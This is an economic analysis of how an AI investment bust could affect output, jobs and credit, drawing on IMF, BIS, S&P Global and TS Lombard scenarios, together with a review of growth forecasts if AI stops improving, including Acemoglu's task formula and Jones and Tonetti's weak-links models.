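A bust can also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI by making credit more expensive and harder to get. When a company's value falls, the gap between its assets and its debts shrinks, so lenders see a higher risk of default and charge more interest. BIS points to direct lending funds, which are nonbank lenders that have quadrupled their lending to AI and IT companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. If those loans went bad, the funds would have less to lend to the smaller companies that also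 rely on them and account for a large share of new jobs.

Lower expectations of productivity would probably affect the economy more slowly. A company that no longer expects AI to make its staff more productive may also cancel the products or offices it had planned on that basis.

The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, but this baseline already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The losses in the IMF's scenarios would look larger if they were measured against a boom that continued at full speed.

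### Four scenarios

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) considered a mild case, in which AI shares fall moderately and financial conditions tighten. That might not meet this report's definition of a bust. Two months later, S&P Global's *AI Bubble Bursting Would Wipe Out 2.5 Million Jobs* (2025) assumed a much worse case, with defaults and lay-offs at technology companies and a sharp cut in bank lending.

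Two scenarios from October 2026 account for a much larger boom. In the IMF's new scenario, AI disappoints investors and they withdraw. The table's results for it come from 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The other scenario comes from Dario Perkins, chief macro strategist at the research firm TS Lombard. 董's *AI崩盘终极推演* describes the forecast in detail.

| Author and date | Assumed shock | Loss of output | Jobs lost | Length |
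|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter financial conditions | 0.4 points off global growth | No figure | Short term |
| S&P Global, December 2025 | AI shares collapse, indebted technology companies default, banks cut lending; the S&P 500 share index loses over 50% | No figure, but the US avoids a recession | Over 2.5 million in the US | No figure |
| IMF, October 2026 | Investors lose confidence in AI's productivity and profits, and investment falls sharply | Global GDP 1.1% lower, US output 1.8% lower | No figure | To 2028 |
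| TS Lombard, October 2026 | Capex boom ends in early 2028; S&P 500 falls 30%, technology shares 40% | US GDP about 2 points lower | Up to 800,000 in the US | Mild recession, with defaults from 2028 to 2030 |

The IMF says its scenario isn't a forecast and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Perkins expects a crash and thinks any one of six triggers could cause it. One is a shortfall in AI revenue, which would have to reach $2.5–3 trillion by 2030, about 14 times today's level, to justify current capex. Perkins considers this nearly impossible. But revenue would have to slightly less than double each year for four years, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading developers' revenue has been tripling. A shortfall is plausible, though less certain than Perkins suggests.

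Press accounts of the IMF's 2026 scenario differ. 凤凰网 reports a loss of up to 1.3 points of global growth in 2028. 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济，宏观政策“救市”空间严重受限*, reports falls of up to 0.4 points in GDP, 1.3 in investment and 0.6 in consumption. The two 1.3 figures may be the same number, reported once as global growth and once as investment. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) charts the effect of its scenarios on the *level* of GDP, and TS Lombard says the IMF's estimate is almost identical to its own estimate of 2 points for the US. The figures in the table fit these two facts best.

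The US makes up roughly a quarter of the world economy at market exchange rates. A 1.8% loss there would account for less than half of a 1.1% global loss, so most of the damage in the IMF's scenario falls outside the US.

TS Lombard's figure of 800,000 covers only the jobs that the data-centre boom will have created by the end of 2027. Losing all of them would raise US unemployment by about half a percentage point. S&P Global's figure of 2.5 million also includes jobs lost elsewhere as households spend less and banks lend less. In the same proportion, losing that many would add about 1.6 points. S&P Global expects no recession after shares lose half their value, which is odd given that Perkins expects one after a fall of 30%. S&P Global's result is hard to compare with the others because it lacks a figure for GDP.

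### Would lenders and central banks contain it?

Perkins expects shareholders to lose about $20 trillion and lenders only $125–190 billion. The second estimate comes from a short calculation:

1. AI-related debt reaches about $2.9 trillion by the end of 2027.
2. About 25% of it, or $725 billion, is at risk.
3. Borrowers default on 35% of the debt at risk between 2028 and 2030, which comes to about $254 billion.
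4. Lenders recover between a quarter and a half of that, and lose the rest.

The result depends heavily on the second step. Companies other than the hyperscalers will owe about $2.1 trillion by then, in bonds, bank loans and private credit. If they defaulted on 35% of that debt, lenders would lose about $370–555 billion. That is still much less than shareholders would lose, but lenders are more likely to respond to losses by refusing credit to others.

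Banks could probably cope with an AI bust. In October 2026 the IMF published a global stress test that combined an AI-led market correction with an energy shock, higher inflation and higher bond yields. *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026) reports that banks were broadly resilient, but a sizeable group was vulnerable. The IMF is also concerned about insurers and pension funds, which hold more assets that they couldn't sell quickly and might have to sell at a loss.

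Perkins and the IMF seem to disagree about how much governments and central banks could do. Perkins thinks the Federal Reserve has plenty of room to cut interest rates, which is one reason to expect a recession no worse than those of 1990 or 2001. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, warned in October that investors shouldn't count on a rescue, because governments have little money to spare and central banks will keep fighting inflation unless the shock is deflationary.

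But Perkins describes an AI crash as that kind of shock, a collapse in demand that would push inflation and long-term interest rates down. A bust would be harder to deal with if it arrived while energy prices were still driving inflation up. That isn't a remote possibility, since the IMF forecasts global inflation of 4.7% in 2026.

### Why a bust could cost more than the boom has added

The IMF estimates that AI investment added about 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2025, according to 界面's *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元，成为增长重要驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a bust only undid that gain, the loss would be little more than a quarter of what the IMF and TS Lombard expect from a bust.

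The US imports much of the equipment, which reduces both the GDP it gains from AI investment and the GDP it would lose in a bust. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and other equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion, but US GDP rises by only $4 billion because the imports are another country's output. Cancelling the data centre would take the same $4 billion off GDP. In TS Lombard's scenario, American technology capex peaks in early 2028 at about 3 percentage points of GDP above its 2023 level, then loses that entire increase, but GDP falls by only about 2 points because imports fall as well.

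Imports therefore reduce both the gain and the loss, so they can't explain why the loss would be larger. Timing partly explains it, because the IMF's estimate covers only 2025, while Perkins has the boom growing until early 2028. If hyperscalers spend a trillion dollars in 2027, there will be considerably more to lose than there is now.

A crash would also destroy wealth outside AI. In Perkins' scenario, shares in other sectors fall by about 20%. If American households bore $10 trillion of the $20 trillion loss and cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion less, or about 1% of US GDP. Those proportions are illustrative, but the drop in spending would be about twice what the IMF estimates AI investment added in 2025. Tighter credit would then affect companies that had gained nothing from AI.

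### The race that leads to overspending

*The AI investment race*, a BIS paper, models why companies might build too much. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant market positions. A firm that spends more improves its own chance of winning but lowers everyone else's, and it has no reason to take the harm to its rivals into account. Goswami's prisoner's dilemma follows the same logic.

A textbook contest, much simpler than the BIS model, shows how this can go wrong. Four companies compete for a market worth $1,600 billion, and each company's chance of winning it equals its share of total spending:

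1. Each company spends $150 billion and has a 25% chance. On average it wins $400 billion, which leaves a profit of $250 billion.
2. One company doubles its spending to $300 billion. Its chance rises to 40% (300 out of 750) and its average profit to $340 billion.
3. The others follow. With all four spending $300 billion, each has a 25% chance again, but average profit is now only $100 billion. None of them can do better by changing its own spending alone.
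4. Together they have spent $1,200 billion to win $1,600 billion, so the sector's net surplus is $400 billion. If the market turns out to be worth only $1,000 billion, the surplus becomes a loss of $200 billion.

Each company acted sensibly, but the sector still lost money because the payoff was smaller than expected. The BIS similarly finds that the sector's net surplus shrinks as competition drives up capital spending, and can turn negative in adverse scenarios.

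The BIS model, which uses data from company accounts and disclosed deals, puts investment at around 1.5 times the level that is best for society. That rises to around three times if demand responds less to price, because extra capacity then lowers prices without bringing in many more customers.

The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. At the lower ratio, the efficient amount would be almost $490 billion, nearly twice what they spent in 2024. At a ratio of three, it would be about $240 billion, close to the 2024 level. A bust that removed only the excess would therefore leave substantial funding for AI, especially at the lower ratio.

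But a bust might not stop there. In the BIS model, the losses from forced sales of chips grow with companies' debts, and rushing to commit money early to get ahead of rivals makes a bust more likely. Trouble at one company can also spread to others through shareholdings and contracts. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company couldn't pay what it had promised, its partners would lose expected sales and the value of their shares in it, and the debt would become riskier.

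The estimate of overspending depends on the assumption that a few winners take most of the market. If many developers end up with a profitable share, the motive to overspend is weaker. In the model, the boom can also survive if AI proves productive enough, but investors are uncertain whether it will.

### What the scenarios leave out

The IMF's 2026 scenario runs to 2028, and in TS Lombard's, defaults continue until 2030. BIS warns of a "protracted investment bust" but doesn't say how long it might last. These exercises can show how deep a recession might be, but they are little help in judging whether AI investment would come back.

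They also take AI's abilities as given. An economist can assume that AI turns out less productive than people hoped, but the economic model doesn't slow AI progress when companies cancel training runs, so it leaves out the part of the loop in which less compute leads to weaker AI models and then to less revenue. S&P Global goes slightly further and expects cuts in innovation spending to reduce long-term investment and potential growth.

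GDP could recover even if AI did not. Perkins expects lower interest rates to revive housing and sales of durable goods, much as rate cuts after the dot-com crash led to a housing boom while telecoms spending stayed low. Investors might then find good returns elsewhere and have less reason to fund AI again.

On the other hand, a recession could bring AI new customers. Perkins warns that companies under pressure to cut costs might automate faster, as happened with internet-related automation in the 2009 recession. That would worsen unemployment and could produce a recovery with few new jobs. But it would also give AI developers revenue when investors had stopped funding them. It is unclear whether that revenue would be enough, because customers trying to save money would also look for the cheapest model.

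### Who could still pay for AI

Hyperscalers have the best chance of continuing to invest. Perkins expects them to survive because their balance sheets are strong, except for Oracle, which is on the list of vulnerable companies. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, also says the large hyperscalers entered this cycle with plenty of cash.

They would also have to meet existing commitments. Meta sold 80% of its $30 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana to an investment firm, and the resulting joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta guaranteed the debt by promising to lease the site for 20 years, but divided the lease into five four-year terms, so only a small part appears on its balance sheet. Perkins estimates such hidden liabilities at $1.5–2 trillion across the AI industry. In a bust, payments on them would leave less cash for new chips.

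Borrowing more might also be difficult. Bond investors who already own a lot of AI debt may refuse to buy more of it, even from a sound company. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) reports that hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. Georgieva, who heads the IMF, suggests using rules on capital and concentration to contain the risk.

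Suppose the four largest hyperscalers spent $1 trillion on capex in 2027 and cut that to about $250 billion, the 2024 level, in 2028. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, they would add about 35% as much compute in 2028 as in 2027. That would still be nearly four times what the same money bought in 2024. AI progress would slow a lot, but these companies could keep training new models if they prioritized research over other uses of their chips.

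Independent developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in a much weaker position, because their investors, suppliers and customers could all run short of money at the same time. According to BIS research that Perkins cites, more than 55% of the investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies. Landymore (2026) reports in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* that Nvidia, for example, has agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and provide another $105 billion towards one of its data centres. Nvidia would find it harder to keep financing its customers if its own sales were falling.

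Perkins also says that about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1% of their customers, mostly unprofitable AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. If so, part of the two companies' revenue comes indirectly from investors and would disappear if they stopped funding the start-ups. Selling shares to the public could help only if the sale came early enough. In October 2026 two Australian data-centre companies postponed their stock market listings because of market volatility far milder than a crash.

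The developers' costs could also rise suddenly. They don't have to count the cost of leasing a data centre until it opens, so several openings in one year could make their accounts look much worse. Perkins compares this to the "teaser rates" on American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, which started low and then jumped.

This is why Perkins thinks capex could cause trouble without falling. Developers have promised to pay data-centre owners, who have borrowed against those promises. Developers without profits can pay only while they keep raising money, so slower growth in capex could be enough to disrupt the payments and the loans that depend on them. Yardeni, however, thinks a slower boom would be healthier. They could both be right about different companies, since a profitable hyperscaler can wait for revenue to catch up, while a developer that needs new funding every year may not be able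 to.

The neoclouds would probably fail first. Some, including CoreWeave, have paid interest of up to 15%. At that rate, a company that borrows $7.5 billion to buy chips owes $1.1 billion in interest in the first year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute a year later, the chips have also lost about $2.1 billion in value. The company needs more than $3 billion in rent to cover these two costs before it pays for electricity. If rents fell, it would quickly become unable to cover its costs.

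Construction and engineering contractors have weak finances too, according to BIS, and depend on hyperscalers' orders. If they failed, existing models would suffer little harm, but the next round of building could start later once investors returned.

Governments could replace only a small part of this money. Offsetting a 50% cut in the four largest hyperscalers' planned 2026 capex would cost about $365 billion a year, more than 1% of US GDP. A public programme of $50 billion a year would equal about 7% of the total planned capex. It could still pay for a lot of research if it rented idle chips cheaply instead of building new data centres.

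Georgieva recommends that countries with capable governments invest public money in AI research and development to complement private money. She also warns that high debts will force hard choices, and that AI itself could shrink tax revenue by reducing income from work. If a bust brought interest rates down, governments could borrow more cheaply for this investment. If inflation stayed high, they would have to fund the investment while paying more interest on their existing debts and supporting people who had lost their jobs.

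## Growth forecasts when AI stops improving

Many published forecasts of AI's effect on growth in effect assume that AI stops improving, although few forecasters present them that way. The economist Tom Cunningham observed this in October 2025, after collecting 14 forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. A typical forecaster started from measurements of how much the AI tools of 2022 or 2023 helped workers, estimated how many jobs those tools would reach, and added up the savings. This calculation leaves out any later improvement in AI, so the result is roughly the growth that would have followed if progress had stopped in 2023.

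Other forecasters assume that AI will keep improving until it can do nearly all work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of estimates for how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade, from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. That assumption is a large part of why the range is so wide.

### Tasks times savings

Several of the low forecasts use a method from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024. It estimates the rise in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined:

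productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

If an economy spends $4.60 of every $100 on tasks that AI helps with, and AI makes those tasks 14.4% cheaper, it saves 66 cents. The labour and capital no longer needed for those tasks can produce about 0.66% more of everything. This is an example of Hulten's theorem, which works well for small savings but becomes less accurate as they grow.

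The figures in this example are Acemoglu's, and they come from four estimates:

1. AI could do or greatly speed up about 20% of the work in the US economy.
2. Within ten years, using AI would be profitable for about 23% of that work, which is 4.6% of the total.
3. Where companies use AI, it cuts labour costs by about 27%.
4. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.

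Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the estimate to 0.53%.

### How much existing AI could add

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, uses Acemoglu's formula but finds that AI could affect 40% of labour income. Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do at least 90% of the work, while Arnon also counts those where it could do between half and 90%. This seems reasonable, since a tool that does most of a task can still save a lot of time.

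Arnon keeps the estimate that 23% of exposed work is worth automating, and assumes that labour costs fall by 25% at first and by 40% eventually. The 25% figure is an average from studies of tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5, which are much weaker than the models of December 2026. More recently, BIS reported that studies of individual tasks often find time savings of 20–50%.

The table below applies the formula to these inputs, using Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of costs in every row. The last row combines Arnon's broadest measure of exposure, 48%, with the top of the BIS range, and assumes that half of the exposed work is worth automating.

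| Inputs | Share of the economy affected | Cost saving on those tasks | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Arnon, current AI | 9.2% | 13% | 1.2% |
| Arnon, after AI improves for two decades or more | 15% | 21% | 3.2% |
| Broad exposure, half worth automating, 50% labour savings | 24% | 27% | 6.4% |

The assumption that half of the work is worth automating is only illustrative, but 23% now looks low. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), reports that the price of using certain leading models has fallen by more than 99%. Work that was too expensive to automate before may well be worth automating now.

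Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek published an even higher estimate in 2023. According to Cunningham's summary, they assumed that AI would make people who work mainly with information 30% more productive, and that such work makes up about 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives 18%, about 27 times Acemoglu's result. Nearly all of the difference comes from the share of the economy that AI reaches, which is 60% in their estimate and 4.6% in Acemoglu's, rather than from how much AI helps the people who use it.

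A stall in AI progress wouldn't settle that disagreement, because companies would still be finding out which tasks the existing models could do profitably. The gains could be anywhere from less than 1% to almost 20% of output.

### Why the extra growth ends

All these gains are level effects, meaning that output rises once and then grows at its old rate. If existing AI eventually makes the economy 6.4% more productive and companies take ten years to adopt it, growth is about 0.6 percentage points a year higher during those ten years. After that, the economy is still 6.4% larger than it would have been, but AI no longer adds to growth.

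Arnon forecasts that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The effect then falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s and eventually to just under 0.04. It stays above zero because the industries that use AI most also tend to have faster productivity growth, and AI makes them a larger part of the economy. AI makes output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Arnon assumes that AI's cost savings keep growing, so the forecast describes a slowdown rather than a complete stall. With current AI alone, the formula gives only about a third of the 2075 gain.

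The formula also leaves out new products and AI's effect on research, which could make growth last longer. Baily and colleagues add one percentage point to annual growth indefinitely because scientists and engineers who use AI make discoveries faster. With that addition, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third without AI.

If AI stalled, "indefinitely" would probably be too optimistic. Like Whitfill and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find. In their model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the number of ideas already found. Suppose existing AI doubled every researcher's productivity and then stopped improving. Ideas would at first arrive twice as fast. Once the number of ideas reached 1.26 times what it would otherwise have been, its cube would be twice as large, and the growth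 rate would be back to normal. Science would gain a great deal, perhaps over several decades, but this too would be a level effect.

### If AI did a fifth of the work for free

Multiplying tasks by savings works less well if AI makes a large part of the economy's work almost free. A hospital with instant, free paperwork still needs nurses and operating theatres, so it can't treat unlimited patients. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. The lower it is, the more the scarcest kind of work limits total output.

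Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such scarce tasks "weak links" and derive an upper limit on the gain. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free, and the other inputs stay fixed, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and is below 1. The derivation is easiest when σ is 0.5. Suppose AI takes over tasks with 20% of costs:

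1. At this elasticity, total output Y follows the equation 1/Y = a/X + b/Z. X is the output of the tasks AI takes over, Z is the output of all other tasks, and a and b are fixed weights.
2. Each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of costs. So a/X makes up 20% of the total and b/Z makes up 80%.
3. If AI can do its tasks in unlimited amounts for nothing, a/X shrinks to zero.
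4. Only b/Z remains, so 1/Y falls to 80% of its old value, and output rises to 1/0.8 = 1.25 times its old level.

Spread over 20 years, a 25% rise adds about 1.1 points a year to growth. That would be remarkable for a rich country, but it is a level effect, so the extra growth would end once the rise was complete. Even this gain assumes that AI does its share of the work infinitely well.

Holding other inputs fixed means that none of the people or machines that used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. If they all moved and were just as productive there, the remaining tasks would get 25% more resources. Output would then rise by another 25%, to 1.56 times its level before automation.

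| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the freed workers and machines stay idle | Output if they all move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 times (0.5 points a year over 20 years) | 1.38 times (1.6 points) |
| 0.5 | 1.25 times (1.1 points) | 1.56 times (2.3 points) |
| 0.75 | 1.95 times (3.4 points) | 2.44 times (4.6 points) |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, since an accountant can't become a nurse overnight, but some accountants, or their children, eventually will. Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, which makes up a third of the economy, for free. With an elasticity of 0.3 and nobody changing jobs, output would rise by just under 20%. If everyone found equally productive work elsewhere, it would rise by almost 80%.

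Their choice of 0.3 has some support. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between individual tasks should be lower than these, because the published estimates also reflect companies automating more tasks when wages rise. Computers' share of US income also fell, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of income on it. These income figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the recent surge in AI spending.

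### What makes growth accelerate

Transformative growth, several times faster than the modern norm, requires a feedback loop in which growth causes more growth. Two main kinds of models predict such growth.

In the first, machines make more machines. At present, production also needs people, so doubling the number of machines less than doubles output. If machines could do every task, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output, a fifth of output invested in new capital, and 5% of capital wearing out each year. With these values, investment adds 8% to the capital stock each year, or 3% after wear, so a fully automated economy would grow 3% a year. If machines became twice as productive, the capital would be worth only 1.25 years of output. The same investment rate would then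 add 16% a year, and the economy would grow 11% a year after wear. Each further improvement would make growth faster.

In the second, AI speeds up research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy can pay for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. They build on a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), which showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated both ordinary production and research, but that bottlenecks might prevent this.

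Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines both kinds of feedback with the process of building AI. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. These increase effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks and do them more cheaply. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more chips. With the model's standard settings, world economic growth reaches about 30% a year by 2035. According to Cunningham, Ege Erdil, who led the work, doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Erdil thinks such growth would take longer to arrive and is uncertain about the model.

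In Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, also in Cunningham's collection, the economy grows about 18% a year if AI automates all work within 20 years. Wages fall by about 85% once there are enough machines to do the work. The model's growth forecast depends completely on AI replacing people.

### When automation stops partway

A stall interrupts both kinds of feedback before AI makes human workers unnecessary. The models then produce results much closer to those of Acemoglu's formula than their headline forecasts suggest.

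In Korinek and Suh's model, growth takes off only after automation passes a threshold at which labour stops being scarce. If AI stopped improving below that threshold, scarce labour would still limit output, and wages would not collapse. The outcome would be very different if AI stopped improving just above it, so the model's forecast for a "partly automated" economy depends on which side of the threshold that economy is on.

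*GATE* can produce very fast growth long before full automation. Cunningham quotes one result of 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks, and another of more than 20% when it can do 30%, presumably with different settings. But these are growth rates while automation is still spreading and investors are spending heavily on the next stage. They don't show what would happen if automation stopped at 40%. The economy would then keep growing for a while as companies bought more chips for the tasks AI could already do, but eventually the remaining human work would limit growth.

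After that, *GATE* would probably forecast too little growth. It leaves out productivity growth from anything other than AI, so little would remain to raise income per person once AI's contribution ran out. But people would still invent better medicines and batteries, so a stall in AI should bring growth back towards its ordinary rate rather than to zero.

Jones and Tonetti model this most explicitly. In one version machines eventually do everything, in another people always keep a few per cent of tasks, and in a third the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. When machines do everything, growth explodes. When people keep some tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

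Even a few permanently human tasks would be enough to limit growth. If machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well and people kept 5%, output would be about 3.6 times as high, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improved at the remaining 5%. The world would be far richer than it is today, so a stall at that point would not mean that AI had fizzled.

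However, the three versions look almost the same for several decades. If machines keep improving relative to people at their historical pace, growth rises only from 2.0% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Growth figures from the next few decades therefore couldn't show whether AI would eventually do everything.

A second set of runs assumes that machines improve everywhere as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, a sign that the model is no longer realistic. The starting rate of 4.2% is about twice the actual rate, so the economy isn't on this path yet.

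Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fast version automates tasks too slowly, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. It accepts much of the reasoning about weak links but thinks AI will remove them sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes most of their disagreement to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated "the vast majority of the weak links". For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

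AI's recent progress in mathematics and research favours the optimists on timing, but it doesn't refute the weak-links argument. If AI stalled today, care work, building work and much of management would still need people, and none of these growth models would predict sustained transformative growth.

### What history suggests about a freeze

Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950, with American businesses still improving their machines but never using them for new kinds of tasks. They estimate that total factor productivity would have grown by about 0.2% a year up to 2023 instead of 1.2%, a loss of 87% of the growth.

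The reason is the same as in the hospital example. Better machines make the automated tasks cheaper, but the remaining tasks soon account for nearly all costs. In the imagined economy, the share of income going to capital falls almost to zero, whereas the actual share in 2023 was 42%. Most past growth therefore came from giving machines *new* tasks and then improving the machines that did them.

If this is right, an AI stall could be worse in the long run than Acemoglu's formula implies. The formula adds AI's effect to ordinary growth, but ordinary growth has depended on continual automation. If AI was going to supply most of the next century's automation, a long stall might push growth below its historical rate.

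The evidence for this is still weak. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, and they describe their numbers as preliminary. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines improved hardly any faster than people across private business, and most of the effect disappears. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57%. An AI stall would also be much narrower than the freeze they imagine. Engineers could still build better farm machinery and robots, and businesses could keep giving existing AI new tasks.

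### Adoption can raise growth after a stall

Growth could speed up after AI stops improving, because businesses take years to adopt a technology. In Arnon's forecast, AI's contribution in 2032 is more than double its 2027 level. The forecast allows for some improvement in AI, but wider use accounts for much of the increase.

According to Arnon, personal computers, the internet and other major technologies spread through workplaces at a similar pace. About 40–50% of workers used each one ten years after it reached the mass market, and adoption continued more slowly after that. Generative AI is slightly ahead of that pace, with 26% of American workers using it in late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release.

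Using AI occasionally is also very different from reorganising work around it. Cunningham's collection includes a survey in which three quarters of large euro-area firms used AI, but fewer than a quarter of their employees used it regularly. Barhoumi and colleagues name unclear regulation, the cost of complying with it, organisational inertia and lack of trust as the main obstacles. A stall wouldn't directly remove any of these obstacles, but it might make companies more willing to reorganise, because the tools they planned around wouldn't be out of date six months later.

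The size of this effect depends on how much existing AI can eventually add and how quickly adoption spreads. If the eventual gain is 6.4% and adoption rises by four percentage points a year, AI adds about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth (6.4% × 0.04). With Baily and colleagues' 18%, it adds about 0.7 points, and with Acemoglu's 0.66%, only 0.03. Slower adoption spreads the same eventual gain over more years. At four points a year, a rise from 25% to 85% adoption would support growth for 15 years.

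Earlier technologies took even longer to affect productivity. Goldman Sachs, whose 2023 forecast Cunningham also summarises, found that productivity booms tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted it. If generative AI followed the same pattern, its boom would start in the early 2040s, counting from the release of ChatGPT. Another of the forecasts, by Aghion and Bunel, puts the delay for electricity at about 30 years.

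Some evidence suggests that AI has already begun to raise productivity. BIS finds that American industries more exposed to AI have had larger productivity gains, partly because their employment has grown more slowly. This doesn't prove that AI caused the gains, since these industries differ in other ways.

### What a bust would subtract

If AI progress stalls without a bust, companies can still buy the computers and software they need to use existing AI. When a technology raises productivity, new equipment becomes more profitable, so companies buy more of it and output rises further. Aghion and Bunel estimate that the long-run gain in output per worker is about 1.5 times the original gain in total factor productivity. Acemoglu's 0.66% gain in total factor productivity would therefore raise output per worker by about 1%.

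A 2024 model by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues at the BIS, also in Cunningham's collection, gives an even larger effect. It assumes that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, which by itself would raise output by 16%. GDP ends up almost 30% higher because companies invest more and industries benefit from one another's gains. A long shortage of finance would put much of the gain beyond 16% at risk.

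The loss from unbuilt data centres is easier to estimate. Suppose a bust keeps the stock of AI equipment and buildings $1 trillion smaller than it would have been:

1. Three quarters of that, or $750 billion, would have been IT equipment. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, this equipment would lose about 29% of its value, or roughly $215 billion, in a year.
2. Investors would also have wanted a return, perhaps 8% on the whole trillion, or $80 billion.
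3. To be worth building, the data centres would therefore have had to produce almost $300 billion a year beyond their running costs, which is about 1% of US GDP.

If the gap lasted for ten years, GDP would be about 1% lower at the end, and annual growth about 0.1 percentage points lower on average. This loss of productive capacity is separate from any recession a bust caused, and could outlast it. The loss would be smaller if the unbuilt data centres would have stood half empty. Living standards would fall by less than GDP, because most of the $300 billion would only have replaced old chips.

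The research that a bust prevents is harder to value. Jones and Tonetti's equation implies that if all research in the economy fell by 10% for five years, ideas would grow by about 0.9% a year instead of 1.0%, leaving about 0.5% fewer ideas at the end. Researchers would later make up part of the shortfall because the easier discoveries would still remain to be made.

The larger risk is that a bust delays AI that would otherwise have taken over more tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slow runs, a ten-year delay hardly affects income by 2040. In the fast runs, income per person is about 1.4 times its old trend in 2030 and 2.4 times in 2040. If a ten-year delay left income at only 1.4 times trend in 2040, people would be more than 40% poorer that year than without the delay, though still much richer than today.

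If AI had hit a technical obstacle anyway, the research cancelled in a bust might have produced little, and the economy would mainly lose some equipment. The lost research matters most if the bust comes while models are still improving.

### Growth in each case

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that typical government and private forecasts put US growth at 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The table adds AI's contribution to these baseline rates, except in the last row, which takes growth rates directly from the models. The baselines may already include a little growth from AI, so some of the totals could be slightly too high.

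For a stall, the cautious figure uses Acemoglu's estimate, and the optimistic one uses Baily and colleagues' one-off gain of 18%, assuming companies fully adopt AI within ten years. The bust row subtracts 0.1 points for missing data centres and excludes any recession. For a slowdown, the cautious figure uses Arnon's forecast, and the optimistic one adds Baily and colleagues' extra point of growth from research. That growth is easier to sustain if AI keeps improving.

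The ranges overlap because the forecasters disagree about adoption and bottlenecks as well as about AI itself. Widespread use of existing AI could produce faster growth for a decade than steady AI progress would in an economy full of bottlenecks. Transformative growth requires both continued progress and AI taking over most of the work that now depends on people.

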